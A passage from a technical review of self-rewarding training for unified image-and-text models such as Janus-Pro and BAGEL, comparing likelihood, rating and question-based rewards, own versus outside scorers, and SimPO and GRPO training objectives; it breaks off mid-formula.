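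Later work has used a model's confidence alone as the reward. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) surveys several such methods. RLIF, which rewards the model's certainty about its answer, reportedly matched ordinary group-relative reinforcement learning, and RLSC gained a lot of accuracy from a few training samples. These results may not carry over to descriptions. Confidence can be a reasonable sign of correctness when a question has one right answer, but a picture has many correct descriptions, and the ones a model is most confident about tend to be generic, such as "A dog".

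### Does the score favour long descriptions?

Hong and colleagues also apply their length-bias argument to descriptions, where the fixed target is the original image. They don't test the claim by comparing the lengths of descriptions before and after training.

The argument is right that the divisor favours neither short nor long descriptions, since the sum runs over 576 image tokens in both cases. But a long description can still contain more information about the image. Suppose the model adds "The canoe has a white stripe" to its sentence about the spaniel, and this addition has a log-likelihood of −4 given the image and −9 without it. In a consistent model, the addition raises the log-likelihood of the image by another 5 nats, so the longer description scores higher.

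For detailed captions, this is what a developer wants. It's a bias only if a longer description isn't a better one, which can happen in at least two ways.

Filler is one thing the reverse score doesn't penalize. A remark such as "Spaniels are a popular breed" is about equally probable with and without the photograph, so it hardly changes the likelihood of the image. The simple score would penalize the extra words, but the reverse score gives the model no incentive to stop writing.

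The other comes from the generator's training. In the second of three training stages, Chen and colleagues dropped the pictures labelled only with category names, which the previous version of the model had used, and trained on dense descriptions instead. A long description therefore looks more like the prompts Janus-Pro learned from in that stage, and may get better likelihoods for that reason, even where the additional words are wrong or empty.

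A simple check would be to add a sentence from an unrelated image's description. The likelihood of the original image should fall. If it rises, the generator is responding to length or style. Adding a true but irrelevant sentence instead would measure how much filler lowers the likelihood.

Length is a bigger problem when the text is an answer to a question. If someone asks how many dogs are in the picture, "One" is a perfect answer, but it gives the generation branch almost no information about the image, and Hong and colleagues' formula conditions on the text alone, without the question. A rambling paragraph about the spaniel and the canoe would score far better. Jiang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Reinforcement Learning for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, also trained Janus-Pro in both directions, but they gave an answer a reward of 1 if it matched a known answer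 and 0 if not. This handles "One" correctly but requires known answers.

### False details

A false statement lowers the score only to the extent that it makes the original image less probable. Some false statements hardly affect that probability. For example, if the model wrongly writes that the spaniel is called Max or that the picture was taken on a Sunday, the score hardly changes because the image tokens contain no evidence against either claim.

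A visible error should lower a description's score, but with a weak generator the score falls only slightly. Suppose the model adds "with a gull overhead" to its description of an image with an empty sky. Suppose the generator draws the gull in only half of the images when the prompt asks for one, and otherwise draws as if the gull weren't in the prompt. The original image then keeps at least half the probability it had before the phrase was added, so its log-likelihood falls by no more than 0.7 nats.

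A correct guess gains much more. Let the generator draw a gull in 1% of images when the prompt doesn't mention one. If the photograph does contain a gull, mentioning it makes this feature 50 times as probable, a gain of 3.9 nats. The balance for different generators is:

| How often the generator draws a requested gull | Gain if the gull is there | Loss if it isn't | Guessing pays off if the chance of a gull is above |
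|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 nats | 0.7 nats | 15% |
| 90% | 4.5 nats | 2.3 nats | 34% |

The last column shows where the expected gain equals the expected loss. With the weaker generator, a model that assigns only a 20% probability to a gull being in the image would still raise its average score by mentioning one. These probabilities are invented, and training on the best and worst candidates uses the order of the scores instead of their size. But it seems right to me that, in general, the more often a generator ignores parts of its prompt, the less a description's score falls for including things that aren't there.

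The score also adds together the effects of true and false details. A description that mentions both the white stripe (+5 nats) and an imaginary gull (−0.7) scores higher than one that mentions neither, so training makes the whole text more probable, including the gull.

Hong and colleagues' results don't rule out this worry. Janus-Pro scored 86.8 before training and 86.6 after on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects are in a picture. A better test would count the things the model invents in its own descriptions, which POPE doesn't do.

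### A small signal in a large sum

The 16 nats between "A dog" and the spaniel sentence are a big difference for a text. Spread over 576 image tokens, they come to 0.028 nats per token. For comparison, a generator that considered all 16,384 codes equally likely would give each token a log-probability of −9.7. If the photograph has a total log-likelihood of −4,000 with no description, the scores look like this:

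| Description | Total log-likelihood of the image | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4,000 | −6.944 |
| "A dog" | −3,998 | −6.941 |
| The spaniel sentence | −3,982 | −6.913 |

Most of the total comes from details that no description mentions, such as the ripples on the water and the exact pattern of the fur. Earlier tokens also make later ones easier to predict, as they do in a prompt. Once the first few squares of the canoe have appeared, the model can predict much of the rest from them, so the word "canoe" helps mainly at the edge where the canoe begins.

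Problems arise when the texture tokens change with the wording in ways unrelated to accuracy. As with long prompts, the small size alone does no harm.

Suppose that switching from one description to the other also shifts each token's log-likelihood by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. If the shifts are independent across 576 tokens, their sum has a standard deviation of 12 nats. Two descriptions with a true difference of 16 nats would then be ranked in the wrong order about one time in eleven, and two with a difference of 5 nats about one time in three. If the standard deviation per token were only 0.1 nats, the total would be 2.4 nats, and the ranking would usually be correct in both cases.

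Shifts in the same direction are worse, because they don't average out. Calling the picture "a grainy photograph" might make every token slightly more probable. At 0.03 nats per token, that adds up to 17 nats, more than the spaniel sentence gained over "A dog". The phrase may well be accurate, but few people would consider it more important than the dog and the canoe. Training on a score over image tokens could therefore lead a model to describe the overall look of pictures.

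One could measure how large these shifts are in Janus-Pro by scoring several paraphrases of the same description. If the paraphrases' scores differ as much as those of good and bad descriptions, the ranking means little. Hong and colleagues suspect some noise in their rewards, and suggest it as a reason why training on only the best and worst candidates worked slightly better than using the whole group.

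One could also score a description by generating a picture from it and comparing that picture with the original. Jiang and colleagues use a similar comparison to train image generation, rewarding a generated image for its similarity to a real one as measured by LPIPS, which compares patches by how alike they look. But scoring descriptions this way would require sampling, and an accurate description of the spaniel could still produce a spaniel in a different place.

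### Image generators without an exact likelihood

The formula at the start assumes that the generator predicts discrete tokens in order, which diffusion models, including the image side of BAGEL, don't do. As *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) explains, computing the exact probability of an image would require an integral over all the noisy intermediate images that could have led to it, which is intractable. Developers instead train these models to maximize a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and the same bound can serve as a score.

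The method takes the original image x and mixes in random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε.

Here t is the noise level, and ᾱₜ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as the noise increases. The network gets the noisy image and the description d, and predicts the noise. The error is

E(d) = the average over t and ε of wₜ · ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, d)‖²,

where ε̂ is the network's prediction and wₜ is a weight for each noise level. A description that fits the image should help the network separate the picture from the noise, so a lower error means a higher estimated likelihood. The 2023 work used this to classify images, by trying the name of each class as the text and choosing the one with the lowest error. To score descriptions, one would put the candidates in place of the class names.

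*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses the same algorithm with models trained from scratch and describes the training objective as a reweighted version of the bound. The error is therefore a proxy for the likelihood rather than a strict bound on it. Even a strict bound would rank descriptions correctly only if its distance from the true likelihood were similar for all of them.

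The estimate also depends on which noise the method draws. Suppose an accurate description gives errors of 0.60 at a low noise level and 0.10 at a high one, while an inaccurate description gives 0.61 and 0.12. The accurate description has the lower error at both levels. But if a developer tested it only at the low level and the inaccurate one only at the high level, the errors would be 0.60 and 0.12, and the inaccurate description would score much better. Using identical noise for every description avoids this.

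A good estimate takes many runs of the network. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) averages over 50 noise levels with Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model. At that rate, scoring eight descriptions of one image would take 400 runs, compared with eight teacher-forced passes for Janus-Pro. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), a survey, lists the computation needed for repeated runs on each candidate as a weakness of the approach.

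Diffusion offers a way to reduce the influence of texture. For object attributes, *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* uses only noise levels 800 to 999, the noisiest fifth of the range. Noise that strong hides textures such as fur and ripples, so the network presumably has to rely more on the text to predict broad shapes and colours. The survey describes another remedy, a mask that gives more weight to errors on the object of interest. Weighting image tokens in a similar way might help Janus-Pro, though the developer would first have to decide which parts of the image matter.

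The survey also reports that diffusion models classify rare concepts better when their generated images cover those concepts better. This supports the concern about the astrolabe, that the score is likely to be least reliable for descriptions of things the generator rarely draws.

Show-o, another unified model, falls between the two types. It represents images as discrete tokens but fills in masked tokens instead of predicting them in a fixed order. In an additional experiment with Show-o, Hong and colleagues estimate the log-probability of an image by unmasking all its tokens in one step, with some of the words in the text randomly removed. This takes little compute, but the model predicts each token without access to its neighbours. If the phrase "red canoe" raises the log-probability of each of 40 canoe tokens by one nat, it raises the estimate by 40 nats. If the model predicted the tokens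 in order, the earlier ones would soon reveal the canoe anyway, and the phrase might add only five nats. One-step estimates may therefore give a stronger signal than ordered ones but exaggerate the importance of large objects. Hong and colleagues report only image-generation results for Show-o, so they don't show how well this estimate ranks descriptions.

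## Choosing between likelihood and verdicts, and between own and outside scorers

A developer can ask the scorer a question about the image and use the answer as the reward, instead of computing a likelihood. The scorer might rate the image on a scale, answer "yes" or "no" to one question about the whole prompt, or answer a separate question about each thing the prompt mentions.

Take the prompt "two cats asleep outdoors" and two images that differ only in whether one of the cats is awake. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

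| Score | Both cats asleep | One cat awake |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Probability of "yes" to one question about the whole prompt | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Average probability of "yes" to three questions | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Prompt likelihood | −0.45 | −0.68 |

The three questions are whether there are two cats, whether both are asleep and whether they are outdoors. For the first image, the probabilities of "yes" are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.99. For the second, the probability that both cats are asleep drops to 0.40 and the other two stay the same. The prompt likelihood falls because "asleep" becomes less probable. Only the rating does not distinguish between the two images.

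### One generator, several kinds of score

Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL with three of these scores. The rating was a number from 1 to 5. The single question was "Does this figure show" followed by the prompt, and the score was the probability of "yes". The third score was the prompt likelihood. Their comparison of training algorithms also includes a result for DVReward, a reward based on many small questions.

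| Score used in training | GenEval | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (BAGEL before training) | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| "Yes" to one question | 83.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| Many small questions | 88.0 | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| Prompt likelihood | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

Training on ratings made the model worse on all three measures, and asking a single question hardly helped. Likelihood did best, but it beat many small questions (DVReward) by only 0.6 to 1.8 points. A different scorer may also contribute to that gap, because DVReward comes from AlphaGRPO, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. When an outside model, Qwen3-VL-30B, computed the prompt likelihood, BAGEL reached 88.3 on GenEval, almost the same as with many questions.

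The training algorithm also matters a lot. DVReward scored 85.0 on GenEval with AlphaGRPO's own algorithm and 88.0 with the newer one that Huang and colleagues used for their main results. The prompt likelihood scored 85.3 with an older algorithm, FlowGRPO, and 89.5 with the newer one. The change of algorithm therefore accounts for about 3 of the 4.5 points between AlphaGRPO's published result and the best likelihood result.

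Asking many small questions takes more work than computing a likelihood. A person or a model has to write the questions, and the scorer must then answer each one for each image. With 16 images and four questions per prompt, the scorer must give 64 answers, whereas the likelihood needs 16 teacher-forced passes.

### Many small questions

Qu, Li and colleagues, in *SILMM*, had a model write its own questions. Their procedure has five steps:

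1. The model writes prompts that combine objects, attributes, numbers and relations.
2. It generates a set of different images for each prompt.
3. It splits the prompt into simple parts and turns each part into a yes-or-no question.
4. It answers the questions about each image.
5. The high-scoring and low-scoring images form preference pairs for training, and the cycle repeats with the trained model.

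With q₁ … q_N for the questions and y for the image, the score is

s(y) = (1/N) · Σ [p("yes" | y, qᵢ) − p("no" | y, qᵢ)], summed over i = 1 … N.

If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the two cat images above score 0.95 and 0.58.

Qu and colleagues applied this to three models and tested them on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts that combine several objects and properties. On its attribute categories (colour, shape and texture), SEED-LLaMA rose from 19.2 to 39.6, DreamLLM from 22.9 to 39.9 and Emu3 from 44.8 to 59.7. Layout, which covers counting and spatial relations, improved by only four or five points for each model. They suggest that the models rarely generated a good layout, which left few good images to choose from, and that the models still have trouble understanding such relations.

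They also varied the score while training DreamLLM:

| Score used in training | Attributes | Layout | DPG-Bench (long, detailed prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DreamLLM before training) | 22.94 | 23.74 | 53.93 |
| Random numbers | 23.41 | 24.81 | 53.89 |
| Share of questions answered "yes" | 25.36 | 23.51 | 54.68 |
| Probabilities, with the whole prompt as one question | 33.66 | 25.93 | 60.13 |
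| Probabilities, with many small questions | 34.85 | 25.51 | 60.95 |

The random scores, which serve as a control, barely changed the model, so the improvement in the last two rows must come from the scores and not just from further training on the model's own images.

Using probabilities instead of counting answers made far more difference than splitting up the prompt. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.95 that both cats are asleep in one image and 0.60 in another. It answers "yes" both times, so counting answers gives both images full marks, while using the probabilities ranks the first image higher.

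It is less clear why one question about the whole prompt worked well for DreamLLM and poorly for BAGEL. DreamLLM was a much weaker generator, so its images probably differed in obvious ways, and Qu and colleagues trained on images from the top and bottom of a set of 30. BAGEL's images were presumably closer in quality, and all 16 in a group influenced the training. A rough score may be enough to pick out the best and worst images in a varied set but not to rank similar ones, though neither team tested this.

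### Why ratings rank similar images badly

A capable generator will often produce 16 images that all deserve a 4 on a five-point scale. If every image gets the same rating, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The opposite problem occurs when a single rating differs. Suppose 15 images get a 4 and one gets a 5, so the mean is 4.06 and the standard deviation is 0.24. If training divides by the standard deviation, the image rated 5 gets an advantage of 3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26. Training then pushes the model strongly towards that image, even if it was barely better than the rest.

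The scorer's probabilities would show how small the difference was. Suppose it gives "4" a probability of 0.55 and "5" a probability of 0.45 for one image, and the reverse for another. Their most probable ratings are a full point apart, but their average ratings, weighted by probability, are 4.45 and 4.55. Using these averages would remove both the ties and the exaggerated gaps. Yuan and colleagues did something similar for text when they averaged three ratings of each answer. Huang and colleagues don't include this variant in their comparison, so ratings might do better with it.

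Coarse ratings easily explain why BAGEL failed to improve, but they are a weaker explanation for its 6.3-point drop on GenEval. Random scores left DreamLLM roughly where it started, although it was trained with a different method. BAGEL's ratings may therefore have systematically favoured the wrong images. Another rating-based reward, VIEScore, had mixed results with AlphaGRPO's algorithm. GenEval fell from 84.0 to 81.7, while TIIF rose from 75.2 to 79.1 on short prompts and slipped from 78.6 to 77.9 on long ones. The damage evidently depends on how the scorer produces the ratings and how training uses them.

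### What ratings can do that a likelihood can't

A model can try to rate images by the same standard for every prompt, whereas prompt likelihoods aren't comparable across prompts. Ratings are therefore better suited to removing bad images from a whole dataset, which is how Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) use them in their UniCorn method.

They had BAGEL write 5,000 prompts in ten categories and generate eight images for each. BAGEL then rated each image from 0 to 10, using written criteria for the category and giving its reasons before the number. If the best image in a group scored below 7, they dropped the group. Applying this threshold is less demanding than ordering 16 similar images, because the ratings only have to separate good images from poor ones.

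BAGEL's GenEval score rose from 78 to 82, and its TIIF score on short prompts rose from 71.0 to 74.7. The largest gain was in drawing legible text, from 24.4 to 46.8 on the text part of OneIG, another image-generation benchmark. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Huang and colleagues, who had a language model rewrite the GenEval prompts first and whose BAGEL baseline was 84.0.

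Han and colleagues also used the written reasons as training data. They trained BAGEL to generate the selected images, recover prompts from its images, predict its own verdicts and turn a poor image into a better one. Removing the verdicts lowered the TIIF result on real-world prompts from 78.4 to 74.8. Training on the selected images alone reduced the perception score on MME, a test of image understanding, from 1,685 to 311. Because a self-rewarding model is its own scorer, such a loss would make a second round of self-scoring worthless.

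Reasons can also help after training. In one AlphaGRPO mode, the model comments on its image and then revises it. This raised GenEval from 84.2 to 88.2 and TIIF on short prompts from 79.1 to 83.9, but it requires extra computation for every image. A likelihood can identify an improbable word in the prompt, but it doesn't describe what is wrong with the picture or how to fix it.

Nor does it show where in the picture the problem is. Jin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SRUM*, get this information by scoring regions separately:

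1. BAGEL generates an image, after first reasoning about the prompt in text.
2. An outside segmentation model proposes boxes around parts of the image.
3. BAGEL scores the layout of the whole image from −1 to 1.
4. BAGEL names the object in each box and scores it from −1 to 1 for relevance and visual quality.
5. Training gives each part of the image a weight that depends on both scores.

They rescale the layout score to between 0 and 1, because two negative scores would otherwise multiply to a positive one. With α for the rescaled layout score and R for the score of a region, the total weight on the region's training error is

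α · R + 0.5.

The constant comes from a second term, which keeps the model close to the image as a whole. Training moves the model towards reproducing the region when the weight is positive and away from it when the weight is negative.

In one example, the prompt is "a microwave hidden by a horse". The layout scored 1.00. The horse scored 0.95, the microwave 0.50 and the floor 0.00, which gives them weights of 1.45, 1.00 and 0.50. A badly drawn region with a score of −0.7 would have a weight of −0.2. But if the layout were also poor, with α at 0.15, its weight would be about 0.4, and the model would learn to reproduce it. Region scores can therefore push the model away from a mistake only when the overall layout is good.

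The example also shows how coarse these scores can be. BAGEL gave exactly 0.95 to every box it identified as the horse, even though the scale is continuous and the boxes covered different parts of the animal. The scoring instructions use 0.95 as their example of a good score, so BAGEL may have copied it.

On T2I-CompBench, BAGEL's overall score rose from 82.2 to 86.6 when it drew directly, and from 84.5 to 88.4 when it reasoned first. A vision-language model from the Qwen2.5-VL family judged these images. With the benchmark's traditional automatic measures, the gains for direct drawing were smaller, between 1.3 and 3.3 points depending on the category. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the older measures, which often miss how objects relate to one another. It could also mean that the Qwen judge overstates the gains.

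Removing the region scores lowered the result by 1.04 points, or by 0.76 when the model reasoned first. On T2I-ReasonBench, which tests prompts that require reasoning, unweighted training on BAGEL's own images raised the result from 43.8 to 45.4, and weighted training raised it to 46.8, so about half of the improvement came without region scores.

A verdict can also cover flaws that the prompt likelihood leaves out, such as distorted hands or an ugly composition, but only if the scorer can judge them and the training targets them. Jin and colleagues asked BAGEL about visual flaws in every region, yet they still list aesthetics among their failures, giving the example "a particularly beautiful chair".

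### Own scorer or outside scorer

All these scores can also come from another model. To test whether that helps, Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL repeatedly with the prompt likelihood as the reward, varying the model that computed it between runs. Each run used groups of 16 images. The outside scorers came from three families of vision-language models.

| Scorer | GenEval | TIIF, short prompts | TIIF, long prompts |
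|---|---|---|---|
| None (BAGEL before training) | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InternVL3.5, 8B | 84.5 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| InternVL3.5, 14B | 84.9 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 83.6 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12B, pretrained only | 88.7 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30B | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235B | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
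| BAGEL itself | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

BAGEL was the best scorer on GenEval and second to Qwen3-VL-30B on both kinds of TIIF prompt. It beat the largest outside model on all three measures.

They repeated the comparison on OmniGen2, whose understanding branch is Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with about three billion parameters. The outside scorer was again Qwen3-VL-30B.

| OmniGen2 | GenEval | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | DPG-Bench | Mean |
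|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.22 | 77.35 | 77.42 | 82.82 | 79.70 |
| Outside scorer | 87.65 | 82.16 | 77.87 | 87.21 | 83.72 |
| Own scorer | 89.05 | 82.11 | 81.31 | 86.92 | 84.85 |

The model's own scorer is 1.1 points ahead of the outside scorer on average, and three quarters of that lead comes from the long TIIF prompts. On short prompts and DPG-Bench, the outside scorer is very slightly better.

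Whatever the explanation, self-scoring is useful to developers. It needs no second model, which saves memory and simplifies the training system, and the results are about as good as with a much larger scorer.

### Does it help to be close to the generator?

Huang and colleagues suggest that a scorer works better when it is closely related to the generator. In their account, BAGEL's two branches share a tokenizer, a vision encoder and training data, so the understanding branch is well suited to the images the generation branch makes. An outside model might interpret these images less well even if it is better at understanding images in general.

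Consistent with this, BAGEL reached only 87.8 on GenEval when its self-scoring left out the generator's image features, the same as with Qwen3-VL-8B as the scorer. Self-scoring's whole advantage over Qwen3-VL-8B on that benchmark therefore depended on these features. But the features also contain extra detail, which might help even if the images came from another generator.

Alternatively, some models may be better suited to predicting captions. Computing a prompt likelihood is close to captioning, and neither size nor skill at following complicated instructions guarantees a good result. This would explain why Qwen3-VL-235B did worse than the 30B version. The model names are also an imperfect guide to size, because the 30B version uses only about three billion parameters per token and the 235B version about 22 billion.

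The Gemma results also support this. The pretrained-only version did better than the instruction-trained one on GenEval (88.7 against 87.5) and on short TIIF prompts (84.3 against 82.0), and tied with it on long ones. Neither version shares any components with BAGEL, so closeness is unlikely to explain the difference. Huang and colleagues suggest that pretraining on image captions resembles the scoring task more than instruction training does. The pretrained Gemma also came within 0.8 points of BAGEL on GenEval. If BAGEL's understanding branch is a good caption predictor, closeness may not be needed to explain its success.

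Chance could also account for much of the gap. BAGEL's results differ from those of Qwen3-VL-30B by +1.2, −0.1 and −0.5 points, an average of 0.2. Huang and colleagues report one result for each scorer and no repeated runs, so there is no estimate of how much the scores would vary between training runs with the same scorer. The GenEval lead persists when the same trained models generate images at a higher resolution (89.8 against 88.3), which makes an accident of testing less likely but doesn't rule out a lucky training run. The limited number of test images adds further error.

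A crossed experiment could separate the first two explanations. During training, BAGEL and OmniGen2 would each score both their own images and the other's. If closeness matters more, each generator should improve most when it scores its own images. If captioning skill matters more, both generators should improve most with the same scorer. Repeating each of the four combinations a few times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

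Jin and colleagues compared own and outside scorers using ratings instead of likelihoods. They replaced BAGEL's scores with those of Qwen2.5-VL models and trained BAGEL again. On T2I-CompBench, BAGEL reached 88.37 when trained with its own scores, 87.52 with the 7B outside scorer's and 88.01 with the 32B one's. When the outside scorers rated only regions and not the whole image, the results fell to 85.78 and 85.53 respectively. Adding the whole-image layout score therefore raised results by 1.7 to 2.5 points, several times the 0.36-point difference between using BAGEL's own scores and using the 32B model's.

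They also checked the scores on a set of saved images and prompts. BAGEL's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the final evaluator's, compared with 0.43 for the outside scorer's. The evaluator came from the same Qwen family as the outside models, so any bias should have favored them. This result is therefore the better evidence that a model can be unusually good at scoring its own images. However, it only shows agreement with another model, and people might not prefer BAGEL's choices. Jin and colleagues don't report repeated training runs either.

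For UniCorn, Han and colleagues built a second training set with Qwen3-VL-235B in place of BAGEL, with mixed results. The TIIF average rose from 73.8 to 74.4 and OneIG from 42.6 to 44.9, but WISE, a test of world knowledge, fell from 55 to 54. The outside model also helped write the prompts, so the swap changed more than the scoring.

Training on self-made data raised scores much more than training on the outside model's data on UniCycle, the paper's own benchmark. A model draws an image from a prompt and answers questions about it, and another model checks whether the answers match the prompt. BAGEL answered every question correctly for 36.6% of prompts before training, 40.0% after training on the outside model's data and 46.5% after training on its own. A model scores higher if it understands its own pictures, so training on self-scored images may improve the result by making the two branches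 agree, which isn't quite the same as drawing what the prompt asked for. That agreement could also lead a scorer to overlook its own generator's mistakes.

### Which to use

The prompt likelihood from a unified model's own understanding branch is the best starting point for ranking several images for the same prompt. It gave the highest GenEval result on BAGEL, and it requires no second model or list of questions.

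If some requirements, such as an exact count, matter more than the rest of the prompt, it makes sense to ask about each one separately and average the probabilities of "yes". Counting the "yes" answers instead loses most of the information. Ratings are more useful for discarding poor images across many prompts, or when the developer wants reasons or needs to know which part of an image is wrong. Ratings should come with written criteria, and the developer should check how often they tie before training on them.

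A generator without an understanding branch needs an outside scorer, and a moderately sized one may be enough. Huang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which only makes images, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the scorer. Its GenEval score rose from 79.8 to 85.7, and its TIIF score on short prompts rose from 74.0 to 84.4. An outside scorer is also the safer choice when the model's own branch describes images poorly. Developers can compare candidate scorers before training by having people mark the better image in just a few hundred generated pairs and counting how often each scorer agrees.

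A specialised reward is hard to beat for a narrow goal that software can check. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 directly on the GenEval score raised that score to 92.8, compared with 85.7 when the reward was prompt likelihood. But on long TIIF prompts, the model trained on GenEval scored only 75.3, compared with 84.6 for the one trained on prompt likelihood, so the specialised reward is a poor choice for a model that has to follow all kinds of prompts.

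## Selecting samples and training on them

Once a developer has a scorer, they have to decide which inputs to train on, how many candidates to sample for each, which candidates to keep, what objective to optimise and how to update the generator.

### Inputs and number of candidates

Training a model to generate images requires only prompts, and training it to describe them requires only images. Hong and colleagues used 5,600 of each. Pan and colleagues used 50,000 prompts that describe objects with positions, quantities and fine details. Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL for 380 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 images per prompt, for a total of 12,160 prompts and about 195,000 images.

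A prompt is useful only if its candidates differ in quality. Suppose each image either follows the prompt or doesn't. The table gives the chance that a group of candidates includes both kinds.

| Chance that one image follows the prompt | 2 candidates | 8 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 2% | 8% | 15% |

Prompts that the model gets right about half the time take the least compute to learn from. Hong and colleagues' eight candidates are plenty for these, and Huang and colleagues' 16 help mainly with prompts that the model almost never or almost always gets right. Doubling the number of candidates roughly doubles the compute, most of which goes to generation, because scoring an image takes only one pass.

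Likelihood scores differ even when all the images are equally good or equally bad, so eight failed images still have a highest and a lowest score, and the model will train on the difference. Methods that use ratings can avoid this by dropping ties or setting a minimum score. Neither rule suits likelihoods, which almost never tie and aren't comparable across prompts.

A developer could instead skip groups where the best and worst scores are close together. The language prior cancels in that difference. However, the cut-off would have to depend on prompt length, because one error changes a long prompt's average less.

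### Keeping only the best and the worst

Hong and colleagues trained on the best and worst of their eight candidates with SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization). They also tried GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which uses all the candidates. SimPO did slightly better on T2I-CompBench, and they suggest this may be because keeping only the extremes removes some of the noise in the scores.

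We can check this with a simple model in which each score is the image's true quality plus an independent random error with the same variance. The leads below are in standard deviations of quality.

| Candidates | Best and worst scores in the right order | Top score's average lead over the mean | Part of the lead that is quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 89% | 1.46 | 0.73 |
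| 8 | 96% | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 99% | 2.50 | 1.25 |

A random pair is ranked correctly 75% of the time, compared with about 96% for the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight candidates, so Hong and colleagues are right that the extremes make more reliable pairs. However, half of the top score's lead is error whatever the size of the group, because a candidate comes top partly through luck. The truly best of eight images would be 1.42 standard deviations above average, but the image with the top score is only 1.01 above.

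It's less clear that this explains why SimPO did better. GRPO already gives small weights to candidates near the average, where most ranking mistakes occur. In the same model with eight candidates, GRPO's weights correlate with true quality at about 0.7, compared with about 0.55 for weights of +1 for the top image, −1 for the bottom one and 0 for the rest. Dropping the middle six images removes noise but also discards information about them.

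SimPO and GRPO also have different objectives, and the small gap between them could be due to chance. To test the explanation, one could run GRPO on only the best and worst candidates, or run SimPO on random pairs from each group, ordered by score.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but some will recur, and sampling more candidates makes these errors worse. Suppose the scorer gives higher scores to images with a blurred background, and 30% of candidates have one. If the bonus is large enough to decide the ranking, the top image has a blurred background in 51% of groups of two and 94% of groups of eight.

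Independent errors push the model in different directions on different prompts, so over a long run they mostly cancel and only slow training, while a recurring error keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

### Preference training with SimPO

For one preference pair, the SimPO loss is

loss = −log σ(β · [ℓ(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁻)] − γ),

where

ℓ(y) = (1/N) · Σ log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x), summed over t = 1 … N.

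- x is the input, such as a prompt.
- y⁺ is the candidate with the better score and y⁻ the one with the worse score.
- N is the number of tokens in the candidate, and yₜ is its token number t.
- π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a token.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β sets how strongly the loss responds to a difference in likelihood.
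- γ is the margin: the lead that the better candidate should have, after multiplying by β.

For images, ℓ is the generator's log-likelihood of the image given the prompt, averaged over image tokens. The prompt likelihood is a separate quantity, used only to decide which image is y⁺ and which is y⁻.

If the better image has a mean token log-likelihood of −5.0 and the worse one −5.1, the difference is 0.1. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the number inside σ is 2 · 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the loss is 0.85. The table shows how the loss changes as the model learns to distinguish the two images. The last column is the factor by which the loss scales the update, leaving out the constant β.

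| ℓ(y⁺) | ℓ(y⁻) | Number inside σ | Loss | Size of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5.0 | −5.1 | −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| −5.0 | −5.25 | 0.0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −5.0 | −6.0 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In the first row, the better image was already more probable, but by less than the margin, so the update is still large. Once the gap is well above the margin, the pair has little further effect.

The loss doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. A pair of images with prompt log-likelihoods of −0.45 and −0.95 counts as much as a pair with −0.45 and −0.46, although the order of the second pair may be due to noise.

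Dividing by N doesn't change which of two Janus-Pro images scores higher, since both have 576 tokens, but it changes the scale. Without the division, a difference of 0.1 nats per token would become about 58 nats, and with β = 2 the loss on such a pair would be practically zero before training began. For descriptions, dividing by N keeps a difference in length from outweighing the difference in probability per token.

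Only the gap between the two images' log-likelihoods affects the loss. If training lowered them from −5.0 and −5.1 to −5.6 and −6.2, the loss would fall from 0.85 to 0.40, even though the better image became much less probable. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), an older objective, measures each likelihood against that of a frozen copy of the starting model. SimPO saves memory by doing without this copy, but its loss has no term that keeps the model close to the starting model.

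### Group-relative training with GRPO

GRPO first turns a group's scores into advantages. For example, four images with prompt likelihoods of −0.45, −0.95, −0.60 and −0.80 have a mean likelihood of −0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.19.

| Image | Reward | Reward minus the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.45 | 0.25 | 1.31 |
| 2 | −0.95 | −0.25 | −1.31 |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 4 | −0.80 | −0.10 | −0.53 |

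SimPO would use images 1 and 2 and drop the others. GRPO uses all four, with images 3 and 4 counting 40% as much.

Training then maximises the average over prompts of

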